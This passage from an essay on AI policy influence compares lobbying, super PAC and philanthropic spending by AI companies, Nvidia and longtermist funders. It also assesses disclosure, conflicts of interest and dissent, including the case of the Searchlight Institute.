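The money also pays for different things. A lobbying report covers work to influence officials on any subject, so Meta's total is not only for AI. Super PACs mostly pay for advertisements aimed at voters. CSET's grants paid for years of research, including work that had nothing to do with chips. Adding these sums together would therefore not give the total spent on any one of these activities.

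Adding the two totals would also count some dollars twice. The Campaign Legal Center counted more than $180 million that AI companies and investors had given to super PACs and to groups that don't have to name their donors. Sledge counted what the super PACs spent, and some of that money came from those gifts.

Even lobbying spending is hard to total. A company's own report should include its payments to outside firms, and those firms report the same fees, so LegiList uses only the larger figure for each client. POGO's numbers imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million between April and June 2026. But *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the same months, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. Half-year figures from the Financial Times, cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene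 pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, suggest that Anthropic spent about $2 million of that. Nvidia should then have spent less than about $2 million, and the three companies together little more than $5 million at most. Double counting may explain the difference.

These totals leave out charitable gifts, which can win a president's goodwill without counting as lobbying. Nvidia gave to the Trust for the National Mall, a charity raising money for President Trump's new White House ballroom. The company may have wanted nothing in return. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked about the gift, Nvidia (2025) replied that private donors had helped to build or restore every monument on the Mall.

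Finally, the comparison depends on whether Anthropic is counted with the AI industry or with the longtermists. Counting it with the industry makes the industry look richer. But Anthropic supports chip controls that Nvidia opposes, so a single total for "the industry" hides one of the main disagreements about chips.

### Disclosure and conflicts of interest

Whether this influence is fair depends less on how much is spent than on whether outsiders can see the money, whether the people involved stand to gain, whether they tolerate dissent, and whether officials can overrule them.

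Open Philanthropy does well on disclosure. It published its grants to CSET and often its reasons for making them, and it named its first fellows. Some other groups in the same tradition have been less open. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, told Matsakis in 2023 that its first money came from anonymous donors in technology and finance. By then it had met two dozen lawmakers. Public First's main organisation is a type of nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, according to Pixel Envy.

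The companies' lobbying is fairly visible, but their allies' campaigns are harder to see. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke FEC disclosure rules. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat.

Voters may not realise that an advertisement has anything to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

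Companies have the clearer conflicts of interest. Nvidia earns more if it can sell more chips, and everyone who hears from its lobbyists knows this. The network's conflicts are less direct, apart from Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, but they have grown as Anthropic has become a political donor. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it goes to elections, but the gift may free up other money for elections.

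### Dissent and the power to overrule

CSET published Jack Corrigan's criticism of policies that focus on enormous AI systems, though some grantees may still keep quiet to protect their funding. Adler describes a similar fear of Nvidia. For months, he had heard that think-tank researchers who published work against the company's interests feared retaliation, amid rumours of attempted firings and hostile press stories. He acknowledged that there was "no smoking gun". His account is second-hand, and he works on AI safety himself, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia punished anyone, but fear can discourage criticism even if the rumours are false.

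Officials have repeatedly overruled the network. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order, dropped the diffusion rule and allowed sales of the H200. These decisions are the best answer to Reich, because although voters cannot remove a foundation, they can replace the politicians who listen to it, and new politicians can change the policy. The answer is weaker when officials know too little to judge the advice they receive, because they may not realise that they should overrule it.

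Nvidia's victories also seem open to challenge. In a public cabinet dispute in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick of failing to keep the company's most advanced chips from China, as Schifrin (2026) reported in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips*.

Campaign money is harder to defend on this standard because it helps choose the people who are supposed to do the overruling. The two AI networks spent $21.3 million in one Democratic primary, for and against Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June. Other candidates who saw this might change their positions without anyone spending money against them. Goldstein (2026), in *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, reports that members of the commission drafting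 the Democrats' AI plan had received unusually large support from the industry's super PACs. As with grants, some of the money probably went to people who already agreed with the donors.

But voters limit what this money can achieve. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

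The objection to campaign money applies to Public First as well as to Leading the Future. It applies much less to CSET, which gave officials research and staff but could not threaten their seats.

### The Searchlight Institute

A case from the other side of the chip debate can test whether people apply these standards consistently. The Searchlight Institute, a new centre-left think tank, has pushed Democrats towards lighter regulation of AI. Jacobin's *The “Moderate” Think Tank Pushing Dems to Loosen AI Rules*, a report by the news site The Lever, found that the institute had not disclosed its board. Its incorporation documents list Simone Coxe as a director. Her multibillion-dollar fortune comes largely from her husband's investments in Nvidia. He joined the company's board in 1993, according to *Tench Coxe*, a page on Nvidia's website.

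Anyone who thinks Moskovitz's money explains CSET's views should be at least as suspicious of Searchlight. Nvidia sells chips for the data centres that Searchlight wants companies to build. The Coxes' fortune already depended heavily on Nvidia when Searchlight opened, whereas Open Philanthropy launched CSET two years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also announced its grant to CSET, while readers of Searchlight's work could not have known about Coxe.

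The defences of CSET also apply here. Incorporation documents show who governs an institute, but not how much a director gave or whether anyone changed a report to please her. Coxe is a prolific Democratic donor and co-founded CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, so she may support a moderate think tank for reasons unrelated to chips. Searchlight could have hired people who already favoured light regulation, and Democrats remain free to ignore them.

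Coxe's seat on the board does not show that Searchlight has changed any Democrat's position. A Gallup poll cited by the Campaign Legal Center found that 70 per cent of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area. Democrats who defend data centres are therefore taking a political risk, which makes it a little more plausible that outsiders encouraged them. But they may also want the jobs or the tax revenue.

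On the published evidence, Searchlight does worse than CSET on disclosure and conflicts of interest. Anyone who condemns only one of them needs a reason other than disliking its policies.

### The critics' own interests

Several of the network's critics would benefit if the public stopped listening to it. David Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, which has stakes in AI companies. According to the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog, the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosure. The administration also has a political interest. Nolan and Forlini describe its attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation.

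A critic's interest in the outcome matters most when a claim rests on the critic's word. If Sacks would call the warnings a "psyop" whether or not they were one, his saying so is almost no evidence. Interest matters less when readers can check the claim against records. Anyone can look up the grants behind Nirit Weiss-Blatt's map of AI safety donors, and the amounts are the same no matter who cites them.

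Transformer's funding led to a dispute of this kind. *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, published by Transformer, examined a nonprofit's payments to the firm that created it. When Transformer asked for comment, Nathan Leamer, Build American AI's executive director, replied that Transformer's funders, including Open Philanthropy, were on "an ideological crusade to stop American leadership in AI". Transformer publishes a list of its donors, so readers can take its funding into account, but those donors have no bearing on whether the nonprofit made the payments.

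A critic with a stake in the debate can mislead people with true facts, so readers should consider what the critic left out as well as whether each claim is accurate. An accurate list of every longtermist grant may give a false impression if it leaves out what the industry spends, and so may an AI safety group's list that covers only Leading the Future's donors.

Doubts about sincerity have similar limits. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously* (Hauser, 2026), Jeff Hauser, who leads the Revolving Door Project, questions the advocates' commitment, arguing that people who really believed in catastrophic risk would give up some of their other political preferences to prevent it. An advocate's refusal to do so may be a reason to doubt their motives or judgment, but it would not show whether AI is dangerous or whether CSET changed the October 2022 controls.
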